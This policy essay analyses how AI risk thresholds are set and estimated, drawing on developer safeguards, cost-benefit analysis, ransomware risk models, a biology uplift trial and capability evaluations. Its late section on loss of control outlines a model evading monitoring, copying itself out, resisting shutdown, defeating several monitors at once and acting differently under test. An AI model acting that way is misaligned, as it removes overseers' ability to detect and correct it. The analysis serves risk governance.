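By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It paused some training for two weeks and taught the model to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, and to widen access for defensive work later. It concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model.

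The capability threshold led to delay and restricted access in this case, but it was much less useful for deciding whether to release the model. That decision depends on the risk that remains after the safeguards, and OpenAI's standard for that risk is the word "sufficiently". A refusal rate of 91.5%, combined with other protections, was apparently enough, but the standard gives no way to tell whether 80% would have been. The remaining 8.5% does not measure the chance of an attack, because it comes from a set of test prompts and there are further filters in addition to the model's refusals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards.

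Stricter safeguards also burden users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and block it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. A more sensitive filter would stop more criminals, but also more people trying to repair their own systems. Koessler and colleagues count this balance between false alarms and missed dangers among the value judgements behind any risk threshold, and in Astra's case OpenAI made that judgement for everybody.

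Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping with novel and potentially far more destructive ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it matters a good deal where CB-2 begins.

Anthropic had already changed the wording of that threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks companies' policies, records that CB-2 previously referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The site has only medium confidence in its record. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and perhaps it was, but the new version looks harder to meet, because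 a model could be very useful to a competent team without replacing the best experts in the world. When one company writes, rewrites and applies the threshold, outsiders have little way to tell whether a change clarifies it or relaxes it. A company can also withdraw a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic uses words rather than numbers to rate the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company had assessed its more capable Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from this source to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating, but a reader cannot tell whether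 the underlying estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

### Borrowing a number from another industry

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators elsewhere have set acceptable levels of risk in three main ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. A few did a cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied a figure from another industry or country.

Because regulators have copied one another, many now use the same limit for any one person's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance is one in a million under British limits on transporting dangerous substances, but one in 100 billion under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator that borrowed an existing limit could therefore choose between figures that differ by a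 factor of 100,000.

Some borrowed rules also give absurd results when the number of deaths is large enough. The Dutch nuclear regulator limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to one in 100,000, and lowers the limit with the square of the number of deaths. At 1,000 deaths the limit is one in a billion. At eight billion it would be one in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros). The Dutch never meant the rule for human extinction. No test or calculation could show that an AI model met such a limit, and a government that took it literally would have to forbid anything even remotely connected to extinction.

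### Calculating what prevention is worth

Cost-benefit analysis avoids the need to borrow. Its basic formula for a safety measure is:

benefit = reduction in probability × number of deaths × value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. That value is then $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

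Now take a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans, and a safety measure that cuts its probability by one in 100,000:

0.00001 × 340,000,000 × $13,000,000 ≈ $44 billion

The measure would be worth taking at any cost below $44 billion, or $130 per American, even though it would almost certainly make no difference to what happens. The same cut in the probability of an accident that kills 50 people, roughly where California's definition of catastrophe begins, is worth only $6,500. So the formula supports enormous spending against some events the law calls catastrophic and very little against others, unless those are much more likely.

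Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley build on this kind of calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending than governments now devote to preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They base their case mainly on what present citizens would pay for their own safety, and would add a modest amount for what those citizens would pay, out of concern for others, to protect humanity's future. Other writers have defended such spending by appealing to longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not demand. They think their own approach would reduce the risk by almost as much as a strictly longtermist policy.

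A regulator could turn the formula into a decision rule. Suppose that delaying a model by a month costs Americans $1 billion in lost benefits. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe above by more than one in 4.4 million. Anyone who takes the danger seriously will probably think that a month of extra testing would do this, but nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of an unprecedented event. An official can therefore use the formula to justify the delay by assuming a slightly larger effect, and an economist working for the company can use it to oppose the delay by assuming a slightly smaller one. The delay could even increase the probability of catastrophe if it gave the lead to a less careful developer.

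The value of a statistical life also stops making sense when the change in risk is large. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $130,000 per person under this method, which is more than most Americans earn in a year. The calculation also leaves out non-Americans, who are about 96% of the people a worldwide catastrophe could kill.

None of this refutes Shulman and Thornley's main conclusion. Even if the $44 billion figure were ten times too high, the measure would still be worth over $4 billion. They make a good case for spending more on prevention in general, but their argument is less useful for deciding whether a particular model may go on sale, because that decision can depend on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

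### When the average has no limit

The formula also assumes that the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman questioned this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). With few observations, people cannot be sure how widely outcomes might vary. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the distribution a "heavy tail", which means extreme outcomes are more probable than under a bell curve. Weitzman found that, under standard assumptions about welfare, the amount a society should pay for protection could then have no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

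A simpler example shows how an average can be infinite. Suppose a type of accident always kills at least 50 people, and the chance that it kills more than *x* people is (50/*x*)^*a*. The smaller *a* is, the heavier the tail. The average number of deaths is 50 plus the integral of (50/*x*)^*a* from 50 to infinity, which is finite if *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 1 or less, larger accidents do not become rare fast enough to offset their size, and the average is infinite.

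| Value of *a* | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Average deaths, no maximum | Average deaths, maximum of 1 million | Average deaths, maximum of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | infinite | 545 | 995 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4.5 | infinite | 14,000 | 1.3 million |

An accident cannot kill more than the eight billion people now alive, so the expected number of deaths is finite after all. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions. Weitzman accepted that some bound must exist, but thought the answer would depend heavily on which bound the analyst chose. The bottom row of the table supports his view, since changing the maximum multiplies the average by about 90.

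The choice of *a* matters even more. With a maximum of eight billion, the average ranges from 100 deaths to 1.3 million. Analysts could estimate *a* from a long record of accidents, but AI has hardly any record, so the result would mostly reflect their assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues likewise consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty. They mention robust decision making as one alternative. Climate and disaster planners use it to test each option against many plausible futures and evaluate it by several measures of success. The method is largely untested for AI, and somebody would still have to decide which futures are plausible and how much to give up in the good ones for protection in the bad ones.

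### The democratic objection

These methods treat the acceptable level of risk as something experts can work out. The democratic objection is that people have to decide it, because a tolerable-risk number determines who bears a danger and who gains from it.

A limit on AI risk might allow a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model helps cause a pandemic. The company's shareholders and customers would receive much of the model's benefit, while everyone would bear the risk, including people in countries where the company doesn't sell it. Another limit could allow the same number of expected deaths but concentrate them among patients in hospitals with old computer systems, and the number alone wouldn't show the difference. People could think either distribution unfair even if they agreed with the calculations.

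Koessler and colleagues concede that risk thresholds draw mainly on the principle of utility, which adds up harms and benefits, and that organisations rarely make the ethical view behind their criteria explicit. They also show that designers can build fairness into a numerical threshold if asked. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

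Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe how a technical term in the academic study of existential risk can hide a value judgement. The field's most influential definitions of existential catastrophe include any permanent failure to achieve humanity's potential, which its founding papers understood as reaching the highest feasible level of technology. Under these definitions, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find this bizarre, but they would not learn of it from reading only that an expert puts existential risk at, say, 10%.

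Cremer and Kemp also object to who is making these judgements. They trace the definitions to a combination of three uncommon views, including total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all possible lives. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. Most people in the field work at a few elite universities or around San Francisco, with disproportionate support from very rich donors. Without claiming that rare views are false, Cremer and Kemp argue that it is dangerous to let a small minority decide which risks everyone should take, and that the minority's remedies could themselves do harm. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, to keep the study of catastrophes separate from theories about which futures are desirable, and to give the public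 a say.

This is a strong objection to any AI limit that depends on the value of trillions of future lives, but it has less force against a limit on deaths among people now alive, which people of almost every moral outlook want to prevent. Shulman and Thornley's method starts from what citizens themselves would pay for safety. But payment is a poor substitute for a vote, because rich people can pay more than poor people for the same safety. Using one average figure for all Americans corrects for this within the United States, but not for people in other countries.

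In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues more broadly that treating a harm as a "risk" is a choice that brings "policy baggage" from the fields where risk regulation developed. Regulators who think in terms of risk tend to focus on harms they can count. They also tend to assume that the technology will be built and look for ways to fix it, so they seldom ask whether anyone should build it. She adds that some models of risk regulation rely on experts' calculations, while others aim for public oversight or have companies manage risks internally. People can therefore agree to regulate AI "by risk" while wanting different models. The EU's acceptance criteria look closest to internal management by companies, with the AI Office monitoring them.

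Part of Kaminski's criticism applies less to catastrophes than to other harms from AI. Deaths are easy to count, but some harms are not. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as risks to fundamental rights. A gradual loss of control would be a harder case than deaths, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a loss. The assumption that development will continue matters for every kind of catastrophe. If a regulator checks only whether a model's risk is below the limit, nobody has to consider whether the public wants the model enough to accept any risk.

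### Could a legislature choose the number?

Defenders of technical regulation can reply, as they can to the worry about technification, that a legislature could choose the limit openly and leave only its application to experts. Koessler and colleagues offer some support for this, since they consider regulators more legitimate than companies when the public carries the risk. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, but they can't remove members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

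AI legislation so far does not work this way. California's law sets precise numbers for the severity of a catastrophe and for training compute but none for probability, and New York and Illinois follow its definition closely. California also requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but the developers choose those thresholds themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For a separate class of "high-risk" systems, the Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", again without a figure. Legislators have put numbers on what is easiest to measure but have not stated how much danger the public should tolerate.

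Older industries offer less of a precedent than the reply suggests. The NRC's commissioners, not Congress, chose the nuclear safety goals. In Britain, a 1974 act gave rise to the principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators, rather than Parliament, attached probabilities to that principle. These cases support a more modest arrangement, in which a public body proposes a number, consults people about it and answers to elected politicians. The NRC consulted the public on its goals, and some researchers want panels of affected groups to have a similar role for AI.

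A number alone would still leave many value judgements to the experts. Koessler and colleagues list several decisions that a risk threshold depends on:

- Which dangers count together. American regulators once limited three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a legislature allowed one in 10,000 for each danger and an agency recognised ten dangers, the total could reach one in 1,000.
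- How long the risk runs. A limit on harm within 12 months would ignore a weapon that takes three years to develop.
- What the comparison is. A model that looks very dangerous beside a world without AI may add little to what competitors already sell.
- What counts as causing harm. A limit could cover attacks that would not have happened without the model, and leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

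A legislature could settle all of these in a page or two. It might prohibit a developer from releasing a model that adds more than one in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an event that kills over 1,000 people. The limit would cover all dangers combined, and the baseline would be a world without that developer's models. This would answer much of the democratic objection, because citizens could understand the rule and oppose it, and a company could not quietly reword it.

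Setting a limit on acceptable risk would not settle the whole question, because experts would still have to agree on how dangerous a model is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* sensibly proposes that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion about a model. Suppose one team put the added risk at one in a million and another put it at one in a thousand. If the limit fell between those figures, the first team would approve the model and the second would ban it. Whoever chose which estimate to use would decide whether the model was allowed, and so would in effect be setting the limit.

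## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

A regulator with a numerical limit on risk still needs an estimate of the risk to compare with that limit. Several research groups have begun to produce these estimates for AI by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the method nuclear engineers use to split an accident into stages and combine their probabilities. The models are crude, and the best-documented ones concern cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide some data.

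### A model of a ransomware attack

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, led the most detailed of these efforts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In each model the expected yearly damage is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

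One scenario involves gangs of about ten criminals who break into small and medium-sized companies, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage such gangs would do without useful help from AI. They started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who work with ransomware suppliers, then narrowed these by size, target and method to about ten gangs. They estimated how often a gang attacks in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year, and settled on 200.

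An attack must get through nine stages, any of which could stop it. The table gives the most likely value for each stage, first without AI and then with the best AI available in October 2025.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a flaw in a public-facing system | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Find the important files and machines | 85% | not re-estimated |
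| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Gather the data | 90% | not re-estimated |
| Keep contact with the malware | 90% | not re-estimated |
| Copy the data out | 85% | not re-estimated |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 82% |
| All nine stages | 6.4% | about 10% |

Without AI, the expected damage is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. Because ransomware is common, Murray and colleagues could check this estimate against real payments. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. One firm counted $813 million in 2024. The rough match is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the plausible number of gangs ranged from one to 40.

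### From test scores to a range

The "With AI" column is harder to justify because nobody has measured how much AI helps real gangs. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests instead. Cybench contains puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts had to judge what a gang could do if its AI could solve a test of a given difficulty.

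Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such answers from each expert in each round. The experts disagreed most about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage, and their disagreement grew as the tests became harder. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI.

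Covering all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so for the other eight Murray and colleagues used a language model prompted to answer as five different specialists. The model also supplied the "With AI" figures in the table. In the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the model's probabilities for individual stages were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates for the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

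A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it, and each quantity has a range of values for every state of those it depends on. The arrows start at the test scores and lead to the number of gangs, their attempts, the stages and the damage. A higher score can therefore raise several of these together, which a list of separate probabilities would miss.

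The output is a range produced by repeated random sampling. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's answers and multiplies the values together, and it does this many thousands of times. Each draw uses a single expert because someone who is optimistic about one stage may be optimistic about all of them. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give a range too wide to use, from about $29,000 to $16 billion a year in the ransomware scenario without AI.

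AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the expected damage in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They left out any improvement in defences and assumed that attackers can get around a model's safeguards. The figures are also out of date. The best score on BountyBench's hardest type of task was 12.5% at the time of the study, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra can break out of a browser's protections.

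*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes coarser estimates for harms with no such data. Assessors go through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and tools, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity in bands, each perhaps ten times the one below, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the answers into a report card. Bands show the uncertainty better than exact figures do, but that uncertainty grows when estimates are multiplied. If an analyst knows the probability of each of four stages only to within a factor of ten, the product could be anywhere within a factor of 10,000.

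### A laboratory trial with novices

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

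The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main question was how many people would complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

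Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even ten completions in the AI group would not have been a statistically significant improvement on five.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI was less useful for assembling DNA because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

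In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helps, but the data are also compatible with a modest hindrance or with more than doubling the success rate. The estimate applies to the models of mid-2025, and the ratio may well be higher now that Claude Opus 5.5 has reached Anthropic's CB-1 threshold.

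### Multiplying the uplift

A risk analyst would want to apply this result to a whole attack. Suppose an attack has five stages and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. The overall chance of success is then 1.4^5, or about 5.4, times what it would be without AI. If the multiplier is at the low end of the interval at every stage, AI cuts the overall chance to about a fifth (0.74^5 ≈ 0.22), and if it is at the high end, AI raises it about 123-fold (2.62^5).

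This calculation makes three assumptions, all of them doubtful:

- The ratio is the same at every stage. In the trial, AI helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA.
- The errors are fully correlated, so that if the true ratio is 2.62 at one stage, it is 2.62 at all of them. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to between about 1.3 and 22 times.
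- Success rates have no ceiling. More than half of the novices grew cells successfully without AI, and 2.62 times 55% is 144%, which is impossible.

The trial also suggests that simple multiplication exaggerates the effect. Multiplying a ratio of 1.4 across three stages would give 2.7 for the core sequence, but Hong and colleagues estimated 1.32 using a statistical model, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that success is correlated across tasks. A person who can grow cells is probably also better than average at producing a virus.

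Under the limit imagined earlier, a model may add at most one in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an event that kills over 1,000 people. Suppose the yearly probability that novices working without AI would cause such an event is one in 500,000, or 0.2 in 100,000. If the model multiplies this probability by 5.4, it adds 0.9 in 100,000 and passes, but if it multiplies it by 123, it adds 24 in 100,000, which is 24 times the limit. Even a multiplier of 22, from the narrower range, would add about four times the limit.

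A legislature could specify in advance which point in the range counts. If it chose the high end, developers would have a reason to pay for larger trials, since more data would usually bring the high end down. This incentive seems sensible, but it would work slowly. Halving the width of the range would take roughly four times as much data, and the first trial occupied a laboratory for eight weeks. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time a larger trial produced results.

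### When the argument is wrong

Analysts can't check their final estimate the way Murray and colleagues checked theirs against ransom payments, because there is no known case of somebody using AI to cause a pandemic. They can test some of the stages, but they have to trust that they chose the right ones and combined them correctly.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that this trust is misplaced. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

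P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

An analyst's report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case the probability of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

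One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that an analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. They distinguish mistakes in the calculation, in the model (the simplified picture of the case at hand) and in the underlying theory. Mistakes in the model and theory are a greater concern for AI analysts than for reactor engineers, because no established theory predicts what a new AI system will do.

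Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The total yearly risk is about one in 10,000. It would still be about one in 10,000 if the developer refined its calculation and got one in a billion.

The correction matters much less for large estimates. If the developer had calculated a risk of 10%, the same assumptions would only have lowered it to 9%. The formula therefore gives us most reason to doubt very low estimates. For example, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Physicists may have had excellent reasons to dismiss the danger, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough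 to support a number that small.

Ord and colleagues do not think this makes estimation hopeless, because a second, independent argument can guard against a flaw in the first. If each has a 10% chance of being unsound, there is only a 1% chance that both are. Independence is hard to achieve for AI, however, because different teams tend to rely on the same tests and consult the same few specialists.

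The formula also depends on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is usually the least certain number. In the developer's case, changing it from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would lower the total probability from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000. A regulator could use the formula to reject an implausibly low estimate, but it would be a poor way to calculate a more accurate one.

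### Risks that nobody has listed

Every estimate so far starts from a scenario that someone has thought of. Andy Stirling, a professor of science and technology policy at Sussex University, sorts dangers by whether we have good grounds for the probabilities and whether we know and agree on the possible outcomes. He reserves the word "risk" for cases where both conditions hold. The AI examples in this table are illustrations, and people could dispute where some of them belong.

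| Stirling's term | Probabilities | Outcomes | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well founded | Clear | Ransomware against small companies |
| Uncertainty | Poorly founded | Clear | A novice makes a known pathogen with AI help |
| Ambiguity | Well founded | Unclear or disputed | People hand more decisions to AI each year and disagree about whether this is a harm |
| Ignorance | Poorly founded | Unclear or disputed | A route to disaster that nobody has described |

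Stirling complains that officials tend to treat all four as risk because only risk yields a single number. Experiments like Hong and colleagues' can turn some uncertainty into risk, but they do not reduce ambiguity, since more data will not settle what people value.

Ignorance is the most serious problem for a numerical limit, because a scenario missing from the model adds nothing to the total. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach from theirs. Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce such omissions by having assessors search systematically through a system's abilities. They also sensibly recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for surprises, but their method doesn't determine how much room is enough.

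### How far experts disagree

Surveys of expert opinion ask for the overall probability directly. The two best-known surveys predate the current generation of models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% among the specialists and about 2% among the superforecasters. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, but their views barely converged.

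Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance of this happening specifically because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a subset of the first and cannot be more likely, so the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to answer. This suggests that many respondents' estimates are not firm.

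These figures are also of limited use to a regulator because they concern all future AI over decades, whereas a licensing decision depends on how much risk one model adds. But an official who accepted the specialists' 3% would tolerate much greater costs to prevent a disaster than one who accepted 0.38%, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### What rough numbers are good for

Modellers reply that people who avoid rough numbers usually use vague words instead, which rest on the same guesses but make them harder to see. When Murray and colleagues' experts had to estimate how many more ransomware gangs AI would create, their discussion showed that they disagreed about what keeps new criminals out. Some thought that AI would bring them in by supplying technical skill. Others replied that skill was not the main obstacle, because ransomware suppliers want partners they can trust, and one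 of the largest had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Researchers could investigate who is right, but they could hardly test a claim that the risk is "moderate".

Rough numbers can also help people choose between safeguards, as they do for reactors. A company deciding between better backups and stricter control of administrator accounts can compare their effects without knowing how many gangs exist. But the comparison fails if attackers switch to another route in response, which Murray and colleagues' models do not cover.

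A third reply is that governments have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned against without large statistical trials to support them. It argues that risk management cannot avoid imprecise and contested expert probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is right, and it justifies acting on a rough estimate, but not a rule that passes a model at 0.9 in 100,000 and fails one at 1.1 when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 20.

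### Misuse and loss of control

These methods work best for misuse because the attacker's steps are mostly known. People carried out cyberattacks and made biological weapons before AI existed, and Chin noted in 2025 that there were no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. Researchers can also measure how much AI helps with harmless versions of the individual steps, as Hong and colleagues did. The weakest input is the estimate of how many people want to carry out such an attack, which intelligence agencies may know more about than AI companies. The methods suit cybercrime best because the estimates can be compared with real losses. An attack with a new kind of pathogen would be much harder to model because the steps might also be new.

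Loss of control fits the method poorly. An analyst could list stages, such as a model evading monitoring, copying itself to outside computers, obtaining money or computing power, and resisting shutdown, but it is hard to put a probability on any of them. A trial can recruit novices who resemble the attackers, but a test of today's model may be weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

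Multiplying the probabilities of each stage is also more likely to mislead here than it is for ransomware. If three monitoring systems each miss one escape attempt in 100, and they fail independently, all three will miss the same attempt one time in a million. But a capable model might look for a method that defeats all three, in which case the rate could be close to one in 100. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Ransomware gangs also look for weaknesses, but analysts can use their past successes to estimate roughly how often they find one.

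Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are starting to provide data on the early stages of a loss of control. With enough of them, analysts might estimate how often AI agents get around their restrictions and how quickly people notice. There is no record of the later stages, in which people try to regain control and fail. For now, a regulator could reasonably ask for a probability range for cyberattacks and for known biological weapons. A number for loss of control would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever supplied it, so the regulator would do better to ask what the developer has done to detect and stop the early stages.

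## What tests and safety cases can prove to a regulator

A developer can give a regulator a model's test results and a safety case, which is a written argument that those results show the model is safe enough. Tests have produced good evidence that some models have dangerous abilities. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability, or that it will behave in use as it did in testing.

### From a task to a claim

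In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something that would help cause a catastrophe. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, uses such evaluations to see how much software work a model can do without human help. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the tasks. METR's set contains 228, according to The Decoder, and METR estimates how long each would take a skilled person.
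2. Set up the model. Testers write the instructions and connect the model to a "harness", software that lets it run commands and see the results.
3. Score the attempts. METR calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.
4. Turn the score into a claim about danger.

A model's time horizon does not measure how long the model can run, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

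Basing a safety claim on the score requires assumptions that no test provides. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research, or of copying itself and operating outside anyone's control. That judgement also relied on METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5, and on the belief that OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. An unreported change in training could have undermined the judgement without changing the score.

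### Why a failure proves less than a success

One successful test is enough to show that a model has an ability, such as breaking out of a browser, provided the testers rule out a leaked answer or a flaw in the task. A failed test could mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also mean that the instructions were poor, a tool was missing or the model refused to try.

A test can also miss a dangerous ability if the tester makes too few attempts. Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of its attempts. A tester who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, while a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. This is a bigger problem for hacking, where a failed attempt often wastes almost no time or money, than for making a pathogen, where it could waste weeks of laboratory work.

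Testers try to remove such obstacles, a process they call elicitation. Hong and colleagues gave their novices models without the usual biology filters, and METR has received what it calls a "railfree" version of an OpenAI model, apparently one with fewer restrictions. But a few testers are unlikely to find everything that millions of users will. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on that company's policy, therefore recommends setting thresholds on the assumption that other people will get more capability out of a model than the testers did.

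OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a new long-running model had led to failures that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. The new tests should catch similar problems, but they offer little assurance about unfamiliar ones.

A model's failure on a test of dangerous abilities is more convincing when the margin is wide. If the model can't do even the easy parts of an attack after experts have tried hard to help it, poor testing probably doesn't explain the result. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that lack of ability was probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe. Developers can no longer make this argument for GPT-6 Astra on cyberattacks, or for Claude Opus 5.5 on known chemical and biological weapons.

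### When models outgrow the test

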